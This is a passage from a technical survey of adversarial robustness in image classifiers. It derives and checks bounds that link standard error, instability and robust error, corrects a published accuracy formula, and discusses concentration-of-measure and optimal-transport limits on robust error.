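On the two ten-class datasets, robust error is close to the lower end of its range, $R = S$. On CIFAR-10, the measured robust error is 48%, while $E + S$ is about 61%. The table is not enough to determine this for the other two datasets, because with 200 classes a perturbation can change one wrong answer into any of 198 other wrong answers. Such changes count towards $S$ but are not corrections.

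The overlap also depends on how strongly training penalises instability. On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in TRADES, a training method that penalises instability directly. Perturbations could correct 91% of the mistakes at the weakest nonzero setting and 39% at the strongest. If the same range held for the model with 93.6% accuracy, its instability would be between about 20.8% and 24.1%. This is only a rough guide, because that model's design and training are different.

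The upper bound is useless for undefended networks. Tao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network had a standard error of 5.6%. Attacks made it misclassify every image it had classified correctly, and helpful perturbations corrected every mistake, so its instability and robust error were both 100% and $E + S$ was 105.6%.

### Estimating the bound without labels

Estimating $E$, $R$ or $B$ requires labels, but estimating $S$ does not. Like $S$, $B$ counts changes of answer, but it requires labels because it counts only changes from correct answers.

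This gives $R \leq E + S$ a use that the exact identity lacks. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, 2019) and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, 2019) both used it to justify training on unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues observed that $S$, the term that needs no labels, is usually the larger. They cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% standard and 46% robust accuracy. Its standard error is 13% and its boundary error is 41%, so its instability is at least three times its standard error.

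Zhai and colleagues also took account of the fact that nobody knows $E$ exactly. Let $\hat{E}$ be the error on $n$ labelled training examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R \;\leq\; S + \hat{E} + \mathrm{Rad} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity, $\mathrm{Rad}$, measures how well the available classifiers can fit random labels. The bound includes it because a classifier chosen for its low error on some examples usually does worse on new ones. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 4.1 percentage points. For a classifier that is already fixed, a fresh test set of the same size gives a tighter bound with no complexity term, and the measured error is within 1.4 points of $E$ with 95% confidence.

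An attack gives only a lower estimate of $S$, so adding it to $E$ does not guarantee an upper bound on $R$. A guarantee needs an upper estimate of $S$, which certificates can supply, also without labels.

Sometimes $S$ follows directly from geometry. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, call it the boundary volume, the probability that an input falls near a point that the classifier classifies differently. A halfspace classifies an input by which side of a flat surface it is on. If inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, only the coordinate perpendicular to the surface matters, so instability at $\ell_2$ radius $r$ is at most the probability that a standard normal variable falls within $r$ of zero. That probability is about $0.8r$ for small $r$. At $r = 0.01$ it is 0.8%, so the robust error is at most $E + 0.8\%$ however the inputs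 are labelled.

Other classifiers can be far less stable on the same inputs. One example, adapted from Lange and Vasilyan, multiplies 100 coordinates together and outputs the sign of the product. Pushing any one coordinate through zero flips the output, and the chance that at least one of the 100 lies within 0.01 of zero is about 55%. If the true labels follow this rule, the classifier has zero standard error but a robust error of about 55%. A halfspace that matches the true labels also has zero standard error, but its robust error is at most 0.8%, so $R$ can differ widely between classifiers with the same $E$.

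### Robust error above the Bayes error

When classes overlap, part of the robust error is unavoidable even without an attacker. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) subtract this part and bound what is left. For two classes, with $E^*$ the Bayes error, they prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(E - E^*) + S\right] \;\leq\; R - E^* \;\leq\; (E - E^*) + S.$$

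The right-hand inequality is $R \leq E + S$ with $E^*$ subtracted from both sides. The left-hand inequality needs a stronger bound than $R \geq \max(E, S)$. A maximum is at least as large as an average, so that bound gives $R \geq \frac{1}{2}(E + S)$, but subtracting the Bayes error $E^*$ from both sides leaves a lower bound that is $\frac{1}{2}E^*$ smaller than the theorem's.

The proof proceeds one input at a time. Let $\Delta = |\eta(x) - \frac{1}{2}|$ measure how far the label at $x$ is from a fair coin toss. The Bayes classifier's error at $x$ is $\frac{1}{2} - \Delta$, and a classifier that disagrees with it there has error $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$, which is $2\Delta$ more.

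If the answer is stable at $x$, the attacker cannot change it, so the excess robust error equals the excess standard error, which is 0 or $2\Delta$.

If the answer is unstable at $x$, the classifier gives both answers somewhere in the ball. The attacker can then find a wrong answer whichever label $x$ has, so the robust error there is 1. Subtracting the Bayes error leaves an excess of $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$. The sum in the theorem counts 1 for the instability, plus $2\Delta$ if the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, which makes the sum exactly twice the excess. If they agree, the sum is 1 and the excess is between $\frac{1}{2}$ and 1.

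The factor of one half has two sources. First, an answer that is both worse than the Bayes answer and unstable is counted twice in the sum, although the attacker gains from it only once. Second, at an input where the two labels are almost equally likely, even the Bayes classifier is wrong about half the time, so an attack can add only the other half. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

In the earlier mixture of ambiguous and unambiguous inputs, $E^* = 6\%$. Suppose a classifier has $E = 8\%$ and $S = 10\%$. Its excess standard error is 2%, so its excess robust error is between 6% and 12%, and its robust error is between 12% and 18%. The simpler bound gives 10% to 18%. On CIFAR-10, the Bayes error seems to be close to zero, so the theorem adds nothing. Its lower bound is then roughly the average of $E$ and $S$, while the simpler lower bound is the larger of the two.

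The same argument works for $K$ classes if $1/K$ replaces one half. An unstable answer still gives a robust error of 1, but at the most ambiguous inputs the best answer is right with probability $1/K$, so the attacker can add only $1/K$ to the error there.

Zhang, Peng and Yang could have kept an exact equation by using $B$, but they chose $S$ because, for a given classifier and radius, it depends only on where the inputs lie, so they could study it with geometry alone. Their simulations suggest that much of the difference between classifiers comes from $S$. With 400 training examples, they chose how much to smooth a classifier by checking either its standard error or its error under attack on held-out data. When they checked only standard error, instability rose sharply with the radius, while the two choices differed only modestly in excess standard error.

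### When nobody searches for the worst perturbation

Camera noise, blur and a fixed shift of the image perturb inputs but are not chosen to make the classifier fail. Under such a perturbation, each input $x$ has a single perturbed version $\tilde{x}$, which may be random. The error after perturbation is $\tilde{E} = P[h(\tilde{x}) \neq y]$, and the share of predictions that change is $\tilde{S} = P[h(\tilde{x}) \neq h(x)]$.

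Now compare three classes: the true label $y$, the old answer $h(x)$ and the new answer $h(\tilde{x})$. If any two of them differ, the remaining one must differ from at least one of those two. Disagreement therefore obeys the triangle inequality, like distance. (*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) uses the same fact to compare a classifier's error on two distributions.) Applying it to each pair gives $\tilde{E} \leq E + \tilde{S}$, $E \leq \tilde{E} + \tilde{S}$ and $\tilde{S} \leq E + \tilde{E}$, or in one line:

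$$|E - \tilde{S}| \;\leq\; \tilde{E} \;\leq\; E + \tilde{S}.$$

For a fixed perturbation, the upper bound has the same form as before, but the lower bound is weaker, and the error can fall below $E$. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong, whereas a fixed perturbation changes that input too, and the classifier may get the changed version right.

The earlier one-dimensional example, in which the classifier's threshold is at 0.45 instead of 0.5 and $E = 0.05$, shows that a perturbation can lower or raise the error. Subtracting 0.05 from every input makes the classifier answer 1 exactly when the original input was above 0.5, so its error drops to 0. Adding 0.05 instead makes it answer 1 for original inputs above 0.40, so its error doubles to 0.10. Both perturbations change 5% of the answers.

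Random noise usually changes far fewer answers than an attacker could. If an input lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat decision boundary in 3072 dimensions, even noise with an $\ell_2$ length of $10\varepsilon$ has less than a 1 in 50 million chance of moving it across. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves more generally that the number of random samples needed to find such a failure grows exponentially with the dimension, even when the noise is much larger than the attack. A classifier can therefore have $\tilde{S}$ near 0 and $S$ near 1.

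Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed measuring $\tilde{S}$ for natural perturbations, which they called flip probability. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) reports that they found networks that resist attacks aren't necessarily robust to natural perturbations. This is possible because natural perturbations can be much larger than the attacker's radius.

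### A formula for accuracy after perturbation

Liu proposes an exact formula in place of these bounds. Let $A = 1 - E$ be the standard accuracy, $A^* = 1 - \tilde{S}$ the share of answers that stay the same, and $\tilde{A} = 1 - \tilde{E}$ the accuracy after perturbation. If all $K$ classes are equally common, both as true labels and as the classifier's answers, then according to Liu

$$\tilde{A} = A(2A^* - 1) + (1 - A^*).$$

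With two classes, there are two ways to be right after a perturbation. The answer was right and stayed the same, or it was wrong and changed. If changes are independent of correctness, each probability is a product:

$$\tilde{A} = A A^* + (1 - A)(1 - A^*),$$

and multiplying this out gives Liu's formula.

Equal class frequencies don't guarantee the independence. Take 20 inputs, ten from each class, and a classifier that makes one mistake in each class. It gives each answer ten times, so Liu's conditions hold, and $A = 90\%$. Suppose a perturbation changes one answer from each class to the other, so $A^* = 90\%$. Accuracy rises to 100% if those two answers were the mistakes, and falls to 80% if both were correct. The formula gives 82% in both cases. Liu's proof assumes independence when it makes the probability of each new answer depend on the old answer but not on the true label.

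With more than two classes, the formula fails even if changes are independent of correctness. Suppose there are ten classes and $A = A^* = 0$, so every answer is wrong and every answer changes. The formula predicts perfect accuracy, but a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer. The proof mistakenly gives each of the $K - 1$ wrong classes the full probability $1 - A$ that the classifier is wrong, instead of dividing that probability among them. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the mistake has no effect.

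If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong class should have weight $(1 - A)/(K - 1)$. The rest of Liu's derivation then gives

$$\tilde{A} = A A^* + \frac{(1 - A)(1 - A^*)}{K - 1}.$$

In the ten-class example, this is $1/9$, or about 11%, because a changed answer can be any of the nine other classes, and only one of them is right.

The correction also changes Liu's conclusion that a more accurate classifier does worse after perturbation when fewer than half of the answers stay the same. Under the corrected formula, this happens only when the fraction that stay the same, $A^*$, is below $1/K$, which is 10% for ten classes.

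Real perturbations are unlikely to satisfy the independence assumption. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) found that a network's outputs fluctuate more under simple changes, such as mirroring the image, when its original answer is wrong, and used this to detect mistakes. Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows the same pattern for worst-case changes, since perturbations could correct 81% of its mistakes but make only 38% of its correct answers wrong.

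An attacker deliberately breaks independence by changing only correct answers, which raises the error to its upper limit, $E + \tilde{S}$. For the CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% accuracy, such an attack changes 18.32% of the answers. Liu's formula predicts an accuracy of 77.6% and the corrected formula predicts 76.6%, while the measured accuracy is 75.28%. Both predictions are close because the model makes few mistakes without an attack. On Tao and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet network, which has 47.2% accuracy without an attack, the same kind of attack changes 25.2% of the answers. The corrected formula predicts an accuracy of 35.4%, and Liu's predicts 48.6%, which is higher than the accuracy without an attack. The measured accuracy was 22.0%.

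## Lower bounds on robust error from standard error

The inequalities between $E$, $S$ and $R$ hold on any distribution and allow robust error to be no higher than standard error. On some distributions, though, robust error must be higher. When inputs are spread over many dimensions in certain ways, any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them also misclassifies some point close to nearly every other input.

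### How an error region grows

Write $M$ for the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is the standard error, $P[M] = E$. Now add every input within $\varepsilon$ of $M$, and call the enlarged set $M_\varepsilon$. These are exactly the inputs that an attacker can push into the error region, so

$$R_{\mathrm{ER}} = P[M_\varepsilon].$$

So far this only restates definitions. The argument also needs an assumption about the data, that any set with probability $E$ becomes much more probable once the points within $\varepsilon$ of it are added. If this holds, no classifier with standard error $E$ can be robust, because its robust error is much larger than $E$ wherever its mistakes lie.

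The argument uses the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer is wrong for the perturbed input itself. The argument would not hold for the usual robust error, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has $R = E$ at every radius.

Let $g(\alpha, \varepsilon)$ be the smallest probability that a set can have after the enlargement if it had at least $\alpha$ before:

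$$g(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \inf\{P[A_\varepsilon] : P[A] \geq \alpha\}.$$

Then $R_{\mathrm{ER}} \geq g(E, \varepsilon)$ for every classifier. Mathematicians have mostly studied the case $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$. The concentration function, $\kappa(\varepsilon) = 1 - g(\frac{1}{2}, \varepsilon)$, is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $\varepsilon$ from a set containing at least half of them. A distribution shows concentration of measure when $\kappa$ falls quickly towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows.

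A good classifier's error region contains far less than half of the inputs, but Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the concentration function is still enough to bound its risk:

- If $E > \kappa(\varepsilon_1)$, then the error-region risk at radius $\varepsilon_1$ is more than one half.
- If in addition $\gamma \geq \kappa(\varepsilon_2)$, then the risk at radius $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ is at least $1 - \gamma$.

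Suppose, for contradiction, that at most half of the inputs lie within $\varepsilon_1$ of a mistake. The remaining inputs form a set with probability at least one half, so all but at most $\kappa(\varepsilon_1)$ of the distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of that set. The error region has probability greater than $\kappa(\varepsilon_1)$, so at least one mistake lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the set. But every input in the set is farther than $\varepsilon_1$ from every mistake, which is a contradiction. The inputs within $\varepsilon_1$ of a mistake therefore make up more than half of the distribution, and enlarging that set by $\varepsilon_2$ leaves out at most $\kappa(\varepsilon_2)$, which proves the other part.

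Many standard distributions concentrate strongly, including the uniform distributions on a high-dimensional sphere and cube. The distribution of any list of $n$ independent entries does too, with $\kappa(b) \leq 2e^{-b^2/n}$, if one measures a perturbation by the number of entries it changes. With 3072 entries and a standard error of 1%, the theorem implies that an attacker who changes 128 entries can raise the error above 50%. The colour values of a photograph are far from independent, so this result does not apply to CIFAR-10.

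### Gaussian inputs and bit strings

Suppose the input's coordinates are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ radius of $\varepsilon$. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least probability when expanded to include every point within $\varepsilon$ of it.

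The growth of a half-space is easy to calculate. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The half-space in which one coordinate is below $t\sigma$ has probability $\Phi(t)$, and enlarging it moves the cutoff to $t\sigma + \varepsilon$. Choosing $t$ so that $\Phi(t) = E$ gives

$$R_{\mathrm{ER}} \geq \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(E) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

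For a standard error of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(E)$ is about $-2.33$. A radius of $\sigma$ raises this to $-1.33$, which corresponds to an error of about 9%, and a radius of $2.33\sigma$ raises it to zero, which corresponds to 50%.

| Standard error | Lowest possible error at $\varepsilon = \sigma$ | At $\varepsilon = 2\sigma$ | Radius that forces 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 64% | $1.64\sigma$ |
| 1% | 9.2% | 37% | $2.33\sigma$ |
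| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% | $3.09\sigma$ |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 4.3% | $3.72\sigma$ |

The number of dimensions, $n$, does not appear in the formula, but it affects how large a perturbation is relative to the input, because inputs have a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In 3072 dimensions that is about $55\sigma$, so a perturbation of $2.33\sigma$ is only 4% as long as the input.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the same formula holds for an $\ell_\infty$ radius. The formula stays the same even though an $\ell_\infty$ attacker may move all 3072 coordinates by $\varepsilon$ at once, because if the classifier's mistakes depend on a single coordinate, moving the others achieves nothing. Their paper also covers Gaussian distributions that vary more in some directions than in others. Under the $\ell_2$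 norm, $\sigma$ then becomes the standard deviation in the most variable direction, so one direction with a large spread is enough to make the bound weak.

Bit strings behave much like Gaussian inputs. The number of ones in a uniformly random string of $n$ bits has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, and each flip changes the number of ones by 1. The sets that grow most slowly as more flips are allowed are balls, such as the set of all strings with fewer than a certain number of ones. Diochnos and colleagues used this to show that for large $n$ an attacker can raise the error from 1% to 50% by flipping about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits, and to 99% by flipping about $2.34\sqrt{n}$. For strings of 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips.

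Actual classifiers can be much less robust than the bound permits. FIND-S had an error rate of one in a million on 100-bit strings. At that rate, the bound allows half of the strings to be about 24 or more bit flips from a mistake, but about 10 flips were enough to reach one.

Some of the perturbations counted in these bounds change the true label. If two equally common classes divide a Gaussian distribution, the formula also applies to each class. Expanding one class by $\varepsilon = \sigma$ raises its probability from 50% to at least 84%, so at least 34% of all inputs belong to the other class but lie within $\varepsilon$ of this one. A bound on perturbations that keep the true label requires each class to concentrate separately, with a gap between the classes.

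### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with such a gap, the two concentric spheres from the earlier example of excessive invariance (500 dimensions, radii 1 and 1.3). They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on another 20 million random test points.

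They then attacked it with a version of PGD that puts the point back on its own sphere after every step, so the true label cannot change. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how this is possible. On a sphere the slowest-growing set is a cap, the part cut off by a flat surface. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, and even a cap with little probability almost reaches it. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake is therefore at most about

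$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - E)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $E$ is the error on that sphere. In 500 dimensions, an error of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error below about two in a million. An error of one in ten million allows about 0.23, which is not far above the 0.18 that the attack found.

The researchers trained 60 models on the task, using three designs and five amounts of data. Whenever a model made enough mistakes for them to estimate its error rate, the distance they measured was close to the theoretical maximum. This held for both a very simple network and one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. On this dataset, a model can therefore become much more robust only by lowering its standard error.

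The simple network's error rate can be tiny without being zero. After a rotation of the coordinates, the network computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ and classifies a point as on the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It is perfect only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Trained on a million points, it had an estimated error of $10^{-20}$, yet 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the faulty coefficients average out. An attacker can cause an error by shifting the length into the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

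With 50 million training points, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. The lower bound is zero when the standard error is exactly zero, although other limits can apply even at the best standard error. When the researchers started a network at a perfect solution and continued training, they could find mistakes again after 1,000 steps, even though its average loss kept falling.

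### Errors in random noise

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph produces images whose distribution is known exactly, unlike the distribution of photographs themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to apply the same geometry to real classifiers.

Start with a linear model. Its mistakes around a given image fill a half-space, so the error rate $q$ in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per colour value determines the distance $d$ from the clean image to the nearest mistake:

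$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ away from the image. In three dimensions, this noise typically has length about 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprisingly close. In the 3072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

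Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and used PGD to look for the nearest mistake. They tested an ordinary network and one trained on noisy images for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most images fell close to the line predicted by the formula. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with mistakes farther away than predicted.

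The formula can be badly off for a single image. At $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest image classified as a poodle at a distance of 0.246, but an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

For the noisy copies, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that requires no assumption about the shape of the error region. If noise leaves the true label unchanged, half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ of a mistake for any classifier. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that all five networks were close to this limit. When a network is near the limit, its mistakes can be much farther from noisy images only if it makes fewer mistakes in noise. Adversarial training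 on CIFAR-10 did reduce the number of mistakes in noise.

Measuring accuracy in noise is therefore a test for new defences that takes little compute. Several published ImageNet defences had seemed to work only because they hid useful gradients from the attack, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. The test can also mislead, because an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise. The link also does not extend to every kind of corruption. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%.

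### Whether real images concentrate

The noise results concern noisy images. Bounding the error on ordinary images would require the distribution of photographs itself to concentrate. Researchers cannot examine every possible error region, but a single region that grows slowly is enough to show that $g$ is small.

Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for MNIST. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and the region is a half-space along the most variable direction. It contains 1% of the images, and the average $\ell_2$ distance from an image to it is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest mistake was only 1.3. The data would therefore permit far more robustness at that error rate.

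Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, and used test images to measure how much that region grew under perturbation. They proved that the measurement for the best region of this type approaches the true value of $g$ as the numbers of boxes and images increase together, but their program might not find that region.

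Prescott and colleagues instead searched for half-spaces, again favouring directions in which the data vary a lot. They also tried both methods on artificial Gaussian data, for which the correct answer is known.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Growth of the best region made with boxes | Growth of the best half-space |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions, radius $\sigma$ | 6.2% to 89.8% | 5.2% to 26.4% |
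| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% to 18.1% | 5.2% to 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% to 28.8% | 5.2% to 7.3% |

On the Gaussian data, a region of 5% must grow to at least 26%, so the half-space was nearly optimal and the boxes were far from optimal. On the images, the half-spaces also grew much less than the boxes. Both columns are upper estimates of $g$, since a better search might find a region that grows less.

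An error region would grow slowly as the attacker's radius increases if, for example, a classifier were wrong on exactly the darkest 5% of photographs. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can lower a photograph's average brightness by at most 8/255. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so the attacker could push only a few of the others into the error region.

Real classifiers do far worse. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard error of 12.7% and an error under attack of 52.96%, whereas Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues found a region whose probability grew from 14.2% to only 29.2%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the region-based estimate of Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the best possible error was about 8.3%, close to the 10.7% of an actual network, but the half-spaces showed that this estimate was too high. Prescott and colleagues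 concluded that concentration is not an important cause of adversarial vulnerability on these benchmarks. Their numbers support this, since enlarging the CIFAR-10 half-space added about one percentage point to its probability, while attacks on the most robust CIFAR-10 model add more than 18 points to its error.

### Restricting the bound to plausible mistakes

A slow-growing region may be one where no sensible classifier would make its mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The slowest-growing error region is a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and a trained classifier would make most of its mistakes between the clusters. The function $g$ does not account for this because it depends only on the inputs,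 not their labels.

Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error regions whose images are about as ambiguous as the ones classifiers get wrong in practice. They measured ambiguity by label uncertainty, which they computed from the human votes in CIFAR-10H. An image's label uncertainty is one minus the share of votes for its recorded label, plus the share for the most popular other label. If the recorded label is "cat" and 60% of people choose cat and 30% dog, the label uncertainty is $1 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7$. A value of 0 means everyone agrees with the recorded label, and 2 means everyone agrees on a different one.

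The average over the whole test set is below 0.1. It is between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that the leading robust models misclassified, so the researchers required an average of at least 0.17.

This lowers the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and a standard error of 8%, the ceiling is about 90% without the requirement and about 82% with it. The best model at the time, which had roughly that standard error, reached 66% robust accuracy.

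Models have since come closer. Bunzel's 2026 comparison covers models published up to 2024, and the most robust of them has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a standard error of 6.4%. A lower standard error can only raise the ceiling on robust accuracy, so by this estimate the model is at least about seven points below the ceiling.

The 82% figure is not a proven limit. The search may have missed a region that meets the requirement and grows more slowly, in which case the true ceiling is higher. The requirement also reflects the mistakes of existing models, and a future model could make different ones. Finally, if Ushio and colleagues are right about the CIFAR-10H votes, those votes overstate how ambiguous the images are.

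Ambiguous images also account for only a small part of today's robust error. Zhang and Evans let one defended model decline to answer on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every declined image. The model had therefore failed on most of the declined images, but nearly 40% of the remaining ones were still vulnerable.

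### Why the bounds are compatible with a trade-off

As a classifier becomes more accurate, the lower bound $g(E, \varepsilon)$ on its error-region risk falls or stays the same. Yet in practice, adversarial training usually makes classifiers more robust and less accurate. Ford and colleagues point out that both can be true if current classifiers' risk is still well above the bound.

On CIFAR-10, the undefended network that Tao and colleagues tested had slightly lower standard error than Bunzel's most robust model, but attacks made it misclassify every image it had classified correctly. Zhang and Evans's estimates put the lower bound on robust error for both models at no more than about 18%. The more accurate network could in principle have been the more robust one, but standard training does not optimize for robustness.

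A classifier whose robust error is already at the lower bound set by its standard error cannot become more robust by accepting more standard error, because that would raise the bound. On the two spheres, trained networks came close to the theoretical maximum robustness, so this trade could not have made them much more robust.

The choice of definition can also make results appear to contradict each other. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues note that a well-known proof of a trade-off uses the corrupted-instance definition, which differs from theirs. That definition counts even the true rule as wrong when a perturbation changes the true label, so reducing this kind of robust error can require a classifier to make mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

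## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

Unlike the concentration bounds, which depend on a classifier's standard error, the optimal robust error is a single limit for all classifiers. It is the smallest robust error that any classifier can have on a given distribution:

$$R^* = \inf_h R(h).$$

It is the counterpart of the Bayes error $E^*$ under attack, and it is never below $E^*$ because $R \geq E$ for every classifier.

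If two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $-2\sigma$ and $2\sigma$, the best classifier without an attacker puts its threshold at 0 and misclassifies 2.3% of inputs. An attacker who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5\sigma$ can also push inputs within $0.5\sigma$ of the threshold across it, which raises the error to 6.7%. No classifier can have a lower robust error, because the attacker can shift every input $0.5\sigma$ towards the other class. The shifted classes are normal with means $\pm 1.5\sigma$, and their Bayes error is 6.7%.

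Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) that the same attack is optimal for Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. The attacker shifts the classes towards each other, choosing the allowed shift that makes them hardest to tell apart. The resulting error depends heavily on the norm. Suppose the class means are $\pm 0.1\sigma$ in each of 400 independent coordinates. Their distance from the origin is $\sqrt{400} \times 0.1\sigma = 2\sigma$, so the Bayes error is again 2.3%. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift all 400 coordinates at once, so a radius of only $0.025\sigma$ raises the optimal error to 6.7%. At $0.1\sigma$ the two classes become identical and the optimal error is 50%.

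### Pairing inputs that cannot both be right

For other distributions, one can find the optimum by looking for conflicts between inputs. Suppose two inputs from different classes are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their $\varepsilon$-balls both contain the midpoint, so the attacker can move either input there. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs, so it can be robustly right on at most one of them.

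Consider four equally likely points on a line, positive at 0 and 4 and negative at 1 and 8, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$. Two points of different classes conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart. Only 0 and 1 are that close, so every classifier fails on at least one of the four points, and $R^* \geq 1/4$. A classifier that answers "positive" below 0.65 and between 2.5 and 6, and "negative" elsewhere, fails only on the point at 1. The minimum is therefore exactly 1/4. (This classifier also gets all four unchanged points right, which is not always possible at the robust optimum.)

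Each point may be counted in only one conflicting pair. Suppose three equally likely points are positive at 0 and 2 and negative at 1. Both positive points conflict with the negative one, but a classifier that accepts a robust error on the negative point can be robustly right on the other two. The lowest robust error is therefore 1/3, not the 2/3 that counting both pairs would give. For two classes and any finite set of equally likely points, König's theorem on matchings shows that the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no point equals the smallest number of points on which a classifier must make a robust error. Dividing that number by the total number of points gives $R^*$.

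### The optimal-transport formula

The same argument works for continuous distributions if one pairs up probability instead of points. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of inputs in two equally common classes. A coupling pairs all of the probability in $P_0$ with all of the probability in $P_1$. Charge 1 for each pair more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and nothing for the rest, and let $D_\varepsilon$ be the lowest possible average charge. Finding such a cheapest pairing is known as an optimal-transport problem. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that

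$$R^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_\varepsilon),$$

and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. In the four-point example, the cheapest coupling pairs 0 with 1 and 4 with 8. Half of the pairs are too far apart, so $D_\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $R^* = 1/4$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula gives the Bayes error.

One direction is the pairing argument. A share $1 - D_\varepsilon$ of the pairs conflict, and the classifier loses at least half of the probability in them. For the other direction, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, according to which

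$$D_\varepsilon = \sup_A \{P_1(A) - P_0(A_{2\varepsilon})\},$$

where $A_{2\varepsilon}$ is $A$ enlarged by $2\varepsilon$. Take a set $A$ that attains this value, and let the classifier answer 1 at every point within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ and 0 elsewhere. It is robustly right on all class-1 inputs in $A$, and the attacker can break class-0 inputs only if they lie in $A_{2\varepsilon}$. Its robust error is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D_\varepsilon)$.

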